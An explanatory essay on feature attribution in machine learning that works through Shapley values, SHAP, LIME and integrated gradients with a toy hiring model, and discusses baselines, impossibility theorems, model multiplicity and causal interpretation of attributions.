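# Feature attribution and the social meaning of what drives a model's decisions

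## What an attribution score is

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. An attribution technique takes one output, such as the score a hiring system gives an application, and divides it among the inputs, assigning each input a number. Researchers developed these techniques because the models that predict best, especially deep neural networks, are usually too complicated for anyone to tell why they made a decision by examining their inner workings. The techniques are part of explainable artificial intelligence, and analysts now apply them to models that score borrowers, estimate a patient's risk of disease or write text.

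Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant who has long experience in the work but a gap in her employment record. She can ask which features of her application lowered her score. She can also ask why a feature such as an employment gap should count against anyone in hiring. Feature attribution addresses the first question. The second can mean several things, and an attribution score alone doesn't settle any of them. Her situation is probably common. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter or rank candidates, though it qualifies the estimate with "allegedly".

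### The basic terms

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of inputs and returns a number. The inputs are called features, such as years of experience, a word in a cover letter, or a patch of a photograph. Developers train the model to predict a target variable, the quantity recorded in the training data. An employer may care about who would do the job well, while the data show only whom earlier recruiters invited to interview. The model then predicts invitations, and an attribution divides that prediction among the features.

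An attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, that divides a model's output, or the change in that output, among the features. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value in this case and its value in a reference case. If a model awards 2 points per year of experience, and an applicant with five years is compared with a reference applicant with eight, experience receives −6. The attributions for all features add up to the difference between the two predictions, a property called completeness or efficiency. Even this formula needs a reference, often called the baseline, which is the input or population that the case is compared with.

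Explanations also differ in scope. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour in general. For example, a hiring model may penalise career gaps heavily across thousands of applications, but that penalty doesn't explain the rejection of an applicant who never had a gap. Most attribution methods are local, and most are also post-hoc, meaning that an analyst applies them after the model has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that a post-hoc explanation may not reflect the true rationale for a prediction, whereas in a linear model the weights themselves are the rationale.

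### Dividing a score between two features

Linear models are easy because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Take a hiring model that breaks this rule and is still small enough to work by hand. E is 1 if the candidate has long experience and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the employment record is unbroken and 0 if it contains a gap. The score is

2E + 2U + 2EU

so each feature alone is worth 2 points, and a candidate with both gets a further 2 for the combination.

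| Candidate | E | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long experience, career gap | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Short experience, unbroken record | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Experience can be credited with either 2 or 4 of the 6 points that separate the last candidate from the first. Adding it raises the score by 2 for a candidate with a gap and by 4 for one with an unbroken record. Both figures are correct because the effect of one feature depends on whether the other is present, which statisticians call an interaction.

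The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953, for players who earn a payoff together and have to share it. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the payoff rises on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. Two features have two orders:

- Experience joins first and adds 2; the unbroken record joins second and adds 4.
- The unbroken record joins first and adds 2; experience joins second and adds 4.

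Each feature averages 3, and the two attributions add up to 6. For n features, write v(S) for the payoff when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

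There are other ways to share out the disputed 2 points, and the usual defence of averaging over orders is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions set by Shapley: the shares add up to the whole payoff (efficiency), interchangeable players receive equal shares (symmetry), a player who never adds anything receives nothing (dummy), and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares (linearity). Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline the proof in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, and the toy model illustrates it. Each of the three terms in the score can be treated as a separate game. In the game 2E, the record never adds anything, so dummy and efficiency give all 2 points to experience. In the same way, the game 2U gives 2 points to the record. In the game 2EU, the features are interchangeable, so each must get 1. Linearity then gives each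 feature a total of 2 + 1 = 3. The result is general because any payoff function can be broken into terms of this kind. Someone who thinks that the bonus for the combination should go to the scarcer feature has to give up symmetry.

Calculating exact scores requires the payoff of all 2ⁿ sets of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Software therefore samples feature orders at random or uses the structure of the model. The best-known family of such tools is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. One member, TreeSHAP, computes exact values for models built from decision trees.

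### Compared with whom

The rejected applicant has long experience and a career gap, so her score is 2. Did the gap matter?

A candidate with experience but a gap in her record scores 2. A candidate with neither experience nor an unbroken record scores 0. The two differ only in experience, so experience receives +2 and the record receives 0, meaning that the gap did not lower her score in this comparison. A candidate with both features scores 6. She differs from that candidate only in her record, so experience receives 0 and the record receives −4, which is the whole shortfall.

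A less obvious comparison is with someone who has short experience and an unbroken record, and who also scores 2. Moving from that person to the applicant takes two changes. If experience changes first, it adds 4 and the gap then subtracts 4. If the record changes first, the gap subtracts 2 and experience then adds 2. Averaged over the two orders, experience contributes +3 and the gap −3.

| Reference | Score of the reference | Experience | Record | Total |
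|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Both features | 6 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Short experience, unbroken record | 2 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Every row is a correct Shapley calculation for the same model and applicant. Whether the gap mattered depends on whom she is compared with. A career adviser who wants to know how much the applicant's experience helped her might reasonably choose the first row, while an applicant who wants to know what separated her from the people at the top of the list needs the second.

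*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference that works for everyone, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can change the attribution fundamentally. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately, as part of the question. Their example is a student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software. The useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, because comparing it with all the essays in the pool would answer a question the student did not ask.

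Their test on loan data shows roughly how large the effect is. They trained a model on Lending Club loan records to predict default, and chose a high-income borrower whose model score of 0.28 would have meant rejection. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, the same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times, with 0.10 and 0.11, so changing the comparison group added three lesser reasons but kept the same main one.

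Many tools use a whole population as the reference. Merrick and Taly prove that the resulting attribution is the average of the attributions computed against each member of the population. If half the applicants in the toy model have neither feature and half have both, the rejected applicant's experience receives +1 and her record −2, which add up to the difference between her score of 2 and the average of 3. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes such figures as explaining why the model gave this output rather than its expected output, but objects that there may be no case with the expected output. In the toy model, the applicant is compared with an average of 3, a score no candidate can get.

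An average attribution can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly explained a bicycle-hire model's prediction of 210 rentals for a certain hour. The hour of the day received an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so these effects nearly cancelled in the average.

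Using a population also requires deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. The software has to fill in values for the features that have not yet joined. It can draw them from the whole population, regardless of the features already present, or only from people who match the applicant on those features. Merrick and Taly show the difference with a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. Among its applicants, 10% are women who lift badly, 40% are men who lift badly and 50% are men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, the unrestricted draw gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting ability. The matched draw gives 0.05 to each, because every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. An auditor who saw the equal scores would wrongly conclude that the model uses lifting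 ability.

Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the matched draw on the grounds that the unrestricted draw feeds the model combinations of features that never occur in the data, and so measures behaviour nobody needs to know about. The moving company still seems to be the stronger example for the rejected applicant's question, which is what this model did with her features. The dispute also bears on the uniqueness theorem, because the four conditions fix the shares once the payoff v is given, and the analyst chooses v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several such choices from the literature, shows that they yield very different results for the same prediction, and concludes that the uniqueness result loses its meaning.

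### Other routes to a number

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to a complicated one near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case with some features switched off, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions. For the toy candidate with both features, the four copies score 6, 2, 2 and 0. With equal weights, the fit gives each feature 3, as Shapley's rule does. If each switched-off feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, the coefficients rise to 3.5, so the attributions depend on how the analyst defines "nearby". Lundberg and Lee found a weighting for which the fit returns the Shapley values exactly. The SHAP tool built on it is KernelSHAP, as Sarpong and Commey explain.

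Gradient methods use each feature's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all its features, so the method needs little computation. If E and U in the toy model can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient for experience is 2 + 2U. For the candidate with both features it is 4, and by symmetry the record's gradient is also 4. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Here the results add up to 8, although the score is only 6, because the slope is steeper at the candidate's values than at lower ones. Gradients can also understate a feature's contribution, because where an output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for a feature that did much to raise it.

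Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, corrects for this by averaging the slope over the whole straight line from the reference r to the case x:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) ) dα

On the line from the candidate with neither feature to the candidate with both, the slope for experience rises steadily from 2 to 4, averaging 3. The attributions are again 3 and 3, which add up to the right total. For the applicant with the gap, measured against the candidate with both features, the slope for the record stays at 4 and the distance is −1, which gives −4. The method gives the same attributions as Shapley's on a model this simple but can differ from it on larger ones. In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The line also passes through points that no applicant could have, such as a half-unbroken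 record, and the model's behaviour there affects the result.

Social scientists have long used experiments for the same purpose. They send out applications that differ in one attribute and compare the responses. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) tests human employers across the United States this way, using fictitious applicants whose names signal race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same design to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It uses four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. Any systematic difference in the scores within pairs is therefore an effect of the name.

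In the toy model, varying one attribute at a time produces effects that add up to more than the score. For the candidate with both features, removing either the unbroken record or the long experience lowers the score by 4. A factorial experiment varies several attributes independently so that every combination occurs. It would show that an unbroken record adds 2 points for candidates with short experience and 4 for those with long experience. The average of the two is the Shapley value of 3, but the experiment would also show the interaction, which the attribution combines into a single number.

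Experimenters can test any feature they can edit. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) removed a required qualification from a résumé (such as the database language SQL) or added a preferred one, and ran 210 résumés 20 times each through four language models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) instead kept the qualifications constant and changed the wording. Even the models that best recognised the stronger candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions. Wording was therefore a feature those models used, though an attribution over a list of qualifications would have missed it. Such experiments average over many résumés, so their results describe a model's overall behaviour. To learn about one rejection, the experimenter has to rerun that applicant's résumé with the missing qualification added.

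### Attribution for language models

For a language model, the features are pieces of the prompt, and the text it produces has to be turned into a number before it can be divided among them. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, do this with Shapley values. They run the model on subsets of the prompt's parts and use the similarity between each answer and the answer to the full prompt as the payoff. Their reference is the empty prompt, to which a language model still produces some reply. Because language models usually pick their words partly at random, the same subset can produce two different answers. Shapley's sum includes each intermediate subset once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the two runs disagree, these terms don't cancel, and the attributions no longer add up to the total being divided. Naudot and colleagues restore the sum by storing the first answer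 for each subset and reusing it, but the explanation then depends on one random draw per subset.

The analyst also has to choose how much text counts as one feature. Language models operate on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a score for a fragment seldom means much to a reader. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) therefore computes Shapley values over larger units that suit the task, such as the structural parts of a program. Interactions between features are a harder problem. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with the moral dilemma removed, so that one answer was clearly right. The model gave that answer 8% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the failure to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing the word with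 "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. The researchers' own method, SPEX, looks for combinations by removing many parts of the prompt at once in a planned pattern. It identified the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failures nearly disappeared.

The choice of reference is also a problem for gradient methods. An ordinary language model, which writes one token after another, has never learned to treat an all-zero input or a padding token as an absence of text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from a zero reference gave far too much weight to the earliest tokens and hid the word that decided the answer, and concludes that the method is poorly suited to large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained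 to fill in masked words. That model has learned that a masked position holds no information, so the mask can serve as the reference. Other researchers have applied the same calculations inside the network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes outputs to internal representations and weights, and notes that attribution patching, a popular technique for this, is the old product of gradient and input under a new name.

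An attribution score also depends on which output is being explained and which tokens may receive credit for it. A language model adds each token it produces to the text from which it predicts the next one, so its own words become features too. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely, but if only the prompt may receive credit, it goes to "black". In a test on 120 short factual questions, 29% of the attribution fell on the model's own previous words and 25% on the question. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content. When Nguyen excluded the model's own words from receiving credit, about half of the five highest-ranked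 prompt tokens changed. Explaining the logarithm of a token's probability instead of the raw score from which the model computes that probability also changed the ranking. These measurements come from one fairly small model and one attribution method, so the percentages may not hold for other systems.

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores should state five things: the quantity explained, what stayed fixed, the output, the process that generated it, and the features eligible for credit. The applicant would need all five if the hiring system were a language model that first summarised her résumé and then wrote "reject". An attribution for the word "reject" over all the preceding text could give most of the credit to the summary. Restricting credit to the résumé while the summary stays fixed would still miss any effect the gap had through the summary. The analyst has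 to explain the summary and the verdict together to include that effect.

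## What attribution can and cannot establish

Suppose the company that rejected the applicant tells her that her career gap received an attribution of −4, measured against a candidate with long experience and an unbroken record. She could conclude that the model's output depends on the gap, that a gap helped predict whom recruiters invited to interview in the employer's records, or that recruiters would have treated her better if she had never stopped working. The first claim is about the model, the second is about the data, and the third is about the world. Any of them can be true while another is false.

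### Claims about the model, the data and the world

The firm's recruiters might never have cared about gaps. They might instead have turned away people whose professional certificates had lapsed, which often happens while someone is out of work. If the records list gaps but not certificates, a model trained on them will learn to mark down anyone with a gap. The model would then depend on gaps, and gaps would carry information about past invitations. But an applicant who had filled the time with unrelated work and still let her certificate lapse would have fared no better with those recruiters. No calculation on the model or the records could reveal this, because neither includes the certificates.

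The features a model depends on can also differ from those that are informative in the data. If the records list the months in which each applicant paid pension contributions, a model may rely on that column instead of the gap, even though the gap is as informative about invitations as before. Conversely, a model trained on few records may pick up a chance pattern and depend on a feature that is uninformative about new applicants.

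An analyst needs access to the model to establish that its output depends on the gap. She edits the employment record in the input, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. A nonzero attribution is not always enough. In the moving company example, one way of filling in absent features gave a nonzero attribution to lifting ability, which the model ignored. She needs records that were not used in training to establish that the gap carries information about invitations, and has to check whether it improves predictions for those people beyond what the other features provide. This check does not settle whether an invitation is the right thing to predict. She needs an experiment to establish that the gap made a difference in the world, such as sending employers pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. Without an experiment, she needs causal assumptions, and the data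 cannot supply all of them.

The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Researchers often call the unrestricted way of filling in absent features "interventional", and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a hard intervention. They also say that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Both descriptions are right, because the software changes a number in the model's input without changing anyone's working life. Sarpong and Commey add that the interventional values and those computed from matching people agree only if all the features are independent of one another, which facts about people rarely are.

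### One score, several behaviours

Although the software computes the attribution from the model itself, the score can be useless to someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that meet two of Shapley's conditions, completeness (also called efficiency) and linearity. The preprint version (2022) gives integrated gradients and SHAP as examples. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, roughly one containing functions that can bend near the case and make up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this requirement. Linear models don't, and for them the attribution does determine the slope.

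Suppose a model adds up a separate function of each feature, and one feature is the length of an applicant's career gap. SHAP and integrated gradients credit the gap with the whole change in its function between the reference and the case. Here the reference has no gap, the applicant has a gap of 12 months, and three such models score the applicant. The steady model subtracts half a point per month. The turning model subtracts a point per month up to eight months, then adds back half a point for each further month, perhaps because the longest gaps in the training data were mostly degree courses. The flat model subtracts a point per month up to six months and nothing after that.

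| Model | Points for no gap | 10 months | 12 months (the applicant) | 14 months | Attribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | −5 | −6 | −7 | −6 |
| Turning | 0 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −6 |
| Flat | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The gap's attribution is −6 under all three models, but the effect of a slightly shorter gap differs. It would have raised her score under the steady model, lowered her score by a point under the turning model, and made no difference under the flat model.

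Suppose an auditor sees only the −6 and must say whether a shorter gap would have helped. Whatever rule she uses, she answers "yes" with some probability p. She is right about the steady model with probability p and right about the turning model with probability 1 − p. These always add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. If the reference is a whole population, bending the function near the applicant may also change the average prediction. The construction then needs one more step, which is to choose a function that cancels this change elsewhere. A rich class contains such a function.

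The method can't tell the three models apart because it is complete. Its attributions must add up to the whole change in output between the reference and the case, and the models reach that same total by different routes. A plain gradient isn't complete, but it would distinguish the models, since its values at 12 months are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. However, it doesn't measure how much the gap counted against her in total.

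The theorem concerns what can happen in a class of models, not how often trained models resemble the turning one. If the developers have forced the model never to reward a longer gap, as lenders sometimes do with credit scores, that constraint rules out the turning model and lets the auditor infer more. Bilodeau and colleagues prove what methods that meet their two requirements cannot deliver. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as a different result, that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. Disagreement between methods is an empirical finding, for which Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues. Across six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

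Bilodeau and colleagues propose that the analyst first define the task the explanation is for, and then query the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. In the example, running each model at 10 and at 14 months is enough to answer the question. Questions that involve many features at once take more queries, but still a feasible number. About 400 runs, regardless of how many features the model has, are enough to estimate what share of small random changes to an application would reverse the decision, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The company can run its model that many times, but the applicant usually has no way to run it.

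Attribution is also limited as a source of advice to applicants. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single method can in general be both robust, meaning that a small change in the case doesn't greatly change the attribution, and sensitive to recourse, meaning that the attribution points towards a change that would secure the desired decision. They give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For example, a staffing agency's model might accept people who ask for at most 20 hours a week or at least 36. An applicant who can adjust her request by up to 8 hours would have to reduce it if she had asked for 27 hours, but increase it if she had asked for 29. An attribution that moves gradually from "fewer" to "more" has to pass through zero in between, where it gives her no direction although a workable change exists. Fokkema et al. suggest allowing the output to be a set of several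 attributions, which at 28 hours would mean telling her about both options.

### When two features carry the same information

All of this concerns one fixed model. Further trouble arises because developers could have obtained a different model from the same data. Return to the records with two columns, the employment gap and the gap in pension contributions. Suppose there are 10,000 past applicants, and the two columns agree for all but 20 of them. Three models could come out of training:

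| Points deducted | Attribution to the employment gap | Attribution to the pension gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for an employment gap | −4 | 0 |
| 4 for a pension gap | 0 | −4 |
| 2 for each | −2 | −2 |

The attributions are for an applicant with both gaps, measured against someone with neither. The models' scores are identical for 9,980 of the 10,000 people, so their accuracy can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Which model the developers get may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

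Large sets of models can predict about equally well while using the features differently. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

A theorem that circulated as a preprint in 2026 shows that the effect strictly limits how features can be ranked. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's own attributions do. It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the equally good models the developers have. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, a sense unrelated to attributions adding up. No ranking can have all three properties if the features are so correlated that some good models rely more on one and some rely more on the other. The proof of this part is short enough to check by hand, so the preprint's standing matters little here. A complete ranking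 must put one of the two gaps first, say the employment gap. If the ranking is also stable, it must put that gap first for every model, which makes it unfaithful for the model that deducts points only for the pension gap.

An analyst has to give up one of the properties. One option is to give up stability, report what one particular model does and accept that retraining may reverse the ranking. An analyst can instead give up completeness by retraining the model many times, averaging the attributions and declaring a tie. In the example, averaging over the models that use a single column gives −2 for both columns. Running SHAP for longer on the same model would not help, because that only removes the error from sampling feature orders, and the instability comes from training.

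Which property to give up depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what the records support should prefer the tie. The rejected applicant needs the account that is faithful to the model that rejected her, especially if she is one of the 20 people for whom the columns differ. Suppose she kept up her pension contributions while out of work caring for a relative. The model that uses only employment deducts four points, the model that uses only pensions deducts none, and the mixed model deducts two. Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between these models, but they could decide her case differently.

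The severity of the problem depends on how the model learns. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, tends to keep one of two near-identical features and drop the other. Boosted trees correct the errors of earlier trees, so a feature that happens to enter early can receive most of the credit. Random forests train their trees separately and spread the credit more evenly. Many rankings also fall outside the theorem. If long experience matters far more than either gap in every good model, it will reliably rank first.

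Rankings seem likely to be least determinate where social conditions make features correlated, though this is an inference from the theorem and its proof does not cover it. Housing costs sort people by income, so income and neighbourhood carry much of the same information about a borrower. If a bank retrained its model on the same loans, the leading reason for refusals could change from income to neighbourhood even though the model refused almost the same people. This should happen less where each feature adds information of its own, because the more accurate models will then tend to use the features in similar ways, and income and neighbourhood are much less alike than the two gaps. Still, a customer would probably regard "your income is too low" and "you live in the wrong place" as very different reasons, and the data may give no basis for choosing between them.

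### Reading scores as facts about the data

Researchers often treat an explanation of the model as a finding about customers, patients or markets. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 56 of them in leading journals. In about 77 of the 181 (42.5%), researchers interpreted the explanations as evidence of relationships in the data. One study used SHAP values to determine which smartphone features customers prefer. Another identified the drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction and recommended measures to managers. Some researchers have proposed machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

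To find out how risky this is, Wang and colleagues simulated data, so that they knew the true relationship between the features and the outcome, then trained models on the data and explained them. They checked whether each explanation had the right direction, meaning that the outcome really rises when the attribution implies it should, and the right strength, meaning that the features came out in their true order of importance. The explanations looked good on average, but the results varied widely, with a long tail of bad failures. High accuracy was necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient, since some of the failures came from models that predicted very well.

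Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause, and other kinds of complexity, such as interactions, mattered little in practice. This fits the example of the two gaps, where the predictions are nearly identical but the attributions differ. As a check, Wang and colleagues compared the explanations of many models with about the same accuracy. When the explanations agreed, they were much more likely to match the truth, particularly on the order of the features' importance. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative.

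A simulation can't show how many of the 77 papers reached false conclusions. It does show that a researcher with one accurate model and one set of SHAP values usually can't tell whether her own conclusion is false. Checking whether several models agree helps her catch results that are accidents of training, but not errors due to a cause missing from the records. If the records omit the lapsed certificates, no model trained on them can account for the certificates, and all the models may agree that gaps matter.

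Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use feature attributions to propose hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means. Econometricians, for instance, try to estimate how a change in a feature affects the outcome directly, rather than through a machine-learning model. They may follow the same people over time, or look for an outside event that shifted the feature for reasons unrelated to the outcome. These methods also rest on assumptions that can be false, but researchers customarily state them so that readers can dispute them.

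### Explanation as a causal question

Karimi (2026) makes the more radical argument, in *Position*, that the whole field has misidentified its subject. In Karimi's view, people who ask for explanations are asking causal questions, and explanation methods keep contradicting each other because they lack the causal models needed to answer them. Karimi sorts these questions by whether they concern the data (such as why most successful applicants are male), how the model turns inputs into outputs, or a decision (such as why a bank refused a loan and what would have changed the answer).

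On this view, a structural causal model would answer all of these questions. It contains an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes and from influences outside the model, together with the probabilities of those outside influences. In the toy hiring model from the previous section, a candidate with short experience and a career gap scores 0. If an analyst edits the input to remove the gap, the score rises to 2. But if the candidate had really stayed in work, she might also have built up long experience, and her score would then have been 6. Attribution software treats the two features as if each could change without affecting the other, whereas a causal model includes the effect of years in work on experience.

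The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for answering the question for this particular candidate. The analyst uses the known facts to infer the outside influences on her case, changes the variable in question, and recomputes everything that depends on it. If the facts indicate that she left school only two years ago, staying in work would have closed the gap without giving her long experience, and the answer is 2 after all.

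Karimi's first theorem is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all the questions if there are no causal cycles and no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables. The second is that the true model is necessary, since any model that differs from it in an equation or in the outside influences gives at least one wrong answer.

The claim of necessity adds less than it appears to, because it follows immediately from a definition and an assumption. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions. Karimi defends the theorems as describing an ideal, much as statisticians measure real classifiers against a best possible one that nobody has. That is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't prove that an explanation without a full causal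 model is worthless. The theorem is about answering every question at once, and most people have only one question. The company can find out whether the model would have accepted the applicant without her gap by editing the form and running the model again, which requires no theory of the labour market.

The causal view is more persuasive when it explains why some explanations are so much harder to produce than others. A trained model is itself a causal system, and its developers can change any input, hold the rest fixed and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which they can't do with a labour market. Data alone seldom make up for this, and Karimi lists the reasons: hidden common causes may lead to the wrong causal structure, the number of observations required grows steeply with the number of variables, and several causal structures often fit the same data equally well. For example,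 a correlation between poor health and unemployment doesn't by itself establish which leads to the other.

Karimi accepts that partial causal models built from what experts already know may be the best available, and that explanations based on correlation may suffice when the aim is to detect patterns, biases or anomalies rather than to intervene. How much causal knowledge is needed then depends on what the explanation is for. Karimi also discusses the objection that structural causal models may not capture how people reason about explanations. "What would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently?" is an ordinary question in court, but it is hard to express as a change in a variable because someone must first decide what a reasonable person would do.

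### The defence of approximate explanations

The case for post-hoc methods is strongest when researchers test the explanations further. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) concedes that such explanations are approximations but argues that science has always made good use of approximations. Physicists and biologists learn from models that leave out most of reality, and they know roughly where those models stop being reliable. Oh proposes that explanations of machine-learning systems can likewise count as true within limits that researchers state openly and check against evidence. For example, a medical model may give weight to an unexpected blood marker. The attribution suggests a biological mechanism, researchers investigate it, and their findings help them choose which part of the model to examine next.

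Oh also appeals to human expertise. Skilled people often make good decisions and explain them badly, and studies of their attention suggest that they partly reconstruct the reasons they report. Oh argues that if people trust experts anyway, it would be inconsistent to demand a complete and literally true explanation from a machine.

The comparison supports less than Oh needs. People trust an experienced doctor's diagnosis because her diagnoses tend to be right. A good record of predictions is likewise a reason to trust a model, but it isn't a reason to believe the explanation that either of them gives afterwards. If experts' explanations are often reconstructions, it is sensible to be careful with those too. The argument from scientific practice avoids this weakness because it relies on the later test, not on the explanation.

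Oh limits the argument to models built for scientific discovery to which researchers have open access, leaving out systems that generate text or images. Oh also excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues for examples. This exclusion need not rule out SHAP and integrated gradients, the methods to which the theorem applies, because the theorem allows them to be informative about some models. An analyst can find out whether hers is one of them by changing the inputs and comparing the results with what the attributions implied. Oh also takes the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues as evidence that methods designed for a specific task can be reliable where general-purpose ones are not.

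Oh and Wang and colleagues give scientists nearly the same advice, which is to treat an attribution as the source of a hypothesis. The rejected applicant, however, has one decision and no way to run further tests, so an approximate explanation is only as reliable for her as the checks the company has already done.

### Uses that survive the objections

An attribution is still a correct account of a calculation if the analyst states the choices behind it, and sometimes that is enough. For example, if a developer finds that a model scored the same person 40 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday, they can use Tuesday's application as the case and Monday's as the reference, and the attribution will show which entries account for the drop.

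Attributions also help developers look for dependences that nobody expected. Suppose that, for many rejected applicants, a large share of the attribution falls on the file format of the résumé. The developers can convert the same résumés to another format and run them again. If decisions change, the model depends on the format, whatever the size of the original attribution. If nothing changes, they have lost little time. Such a test justified discarding SHAP's explanation in the study of the altered trolley problem.

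If the dependence is real, the developers can retrain the model a few times to see whether it persists. A dependence that appears in every version probably reflects something in the records, whereas one that appears in only some versions is specific to those models. Neither result shows that format affects anyone's chances with human recruiters. To establish that, someone would have to send real employers the same résumé in both formats.

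A false lead only leads to an unnecessary test, but a dependence that receives a small attribution may never be tested. A low score therefore can't establish that a model doesn't use a piece of information. In the example with the two columns, when the model deducts points only for pension gaps, the employment gap receives an attribution of exactly zero. That attribution is faithful because the model doesn't use the employment column, but the model still marks down nearly every applicant who has been out of work. An auditor who wants to know whether people with career gaps fare worse has to compare the decisions they receive with those other applicants receive.

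## When a feature is a social category

Attribution software starts from a table with one row per person and one column per feature. Someone has already decided which facts about people get a column, which facts share a column, and which values each column can hold. These decisions affect every attribution score, and they are hardest to defend when a column stands for a category such as race or sex.

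### Choices made before the calculation

Feature attribution can assign credit or blame only to facts that have a column in the data. In the earlier example, the employer's records listed career gaps but not lapsed certificates, so the method assigned the blame to the gaps. A column for race also requires rules for classifying people, and those rules change. *Theory In, Theory Out* (Radford and Joseph, 2020) cites the sociologists Omi and Winant, who hold that political, economic and social forces continually remake racial categories. In the United States, who counts as Black or white, and the consequences of being classified as either, have changed dramatically over time. Two datasets with a column called "race" may therefore record different things.

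How features are grouped also affects their attributions, even when the model's decisions stay the same. In the toy hiring model, the candidate with long experience and an unbroken record scores 6, and each feature receives 3 when the reference has neither. Suppose the form has separate questions about gaps before and since 2020, and the record counts as unbroken only if there are none in either period. Every candidate scores as before, but the software now has three features to credit. Experience keeps its 2 points, and the two answers split the 2 points for the record. The bonus for the combination now requires all three features, so each receives two-thirds of a point from it.

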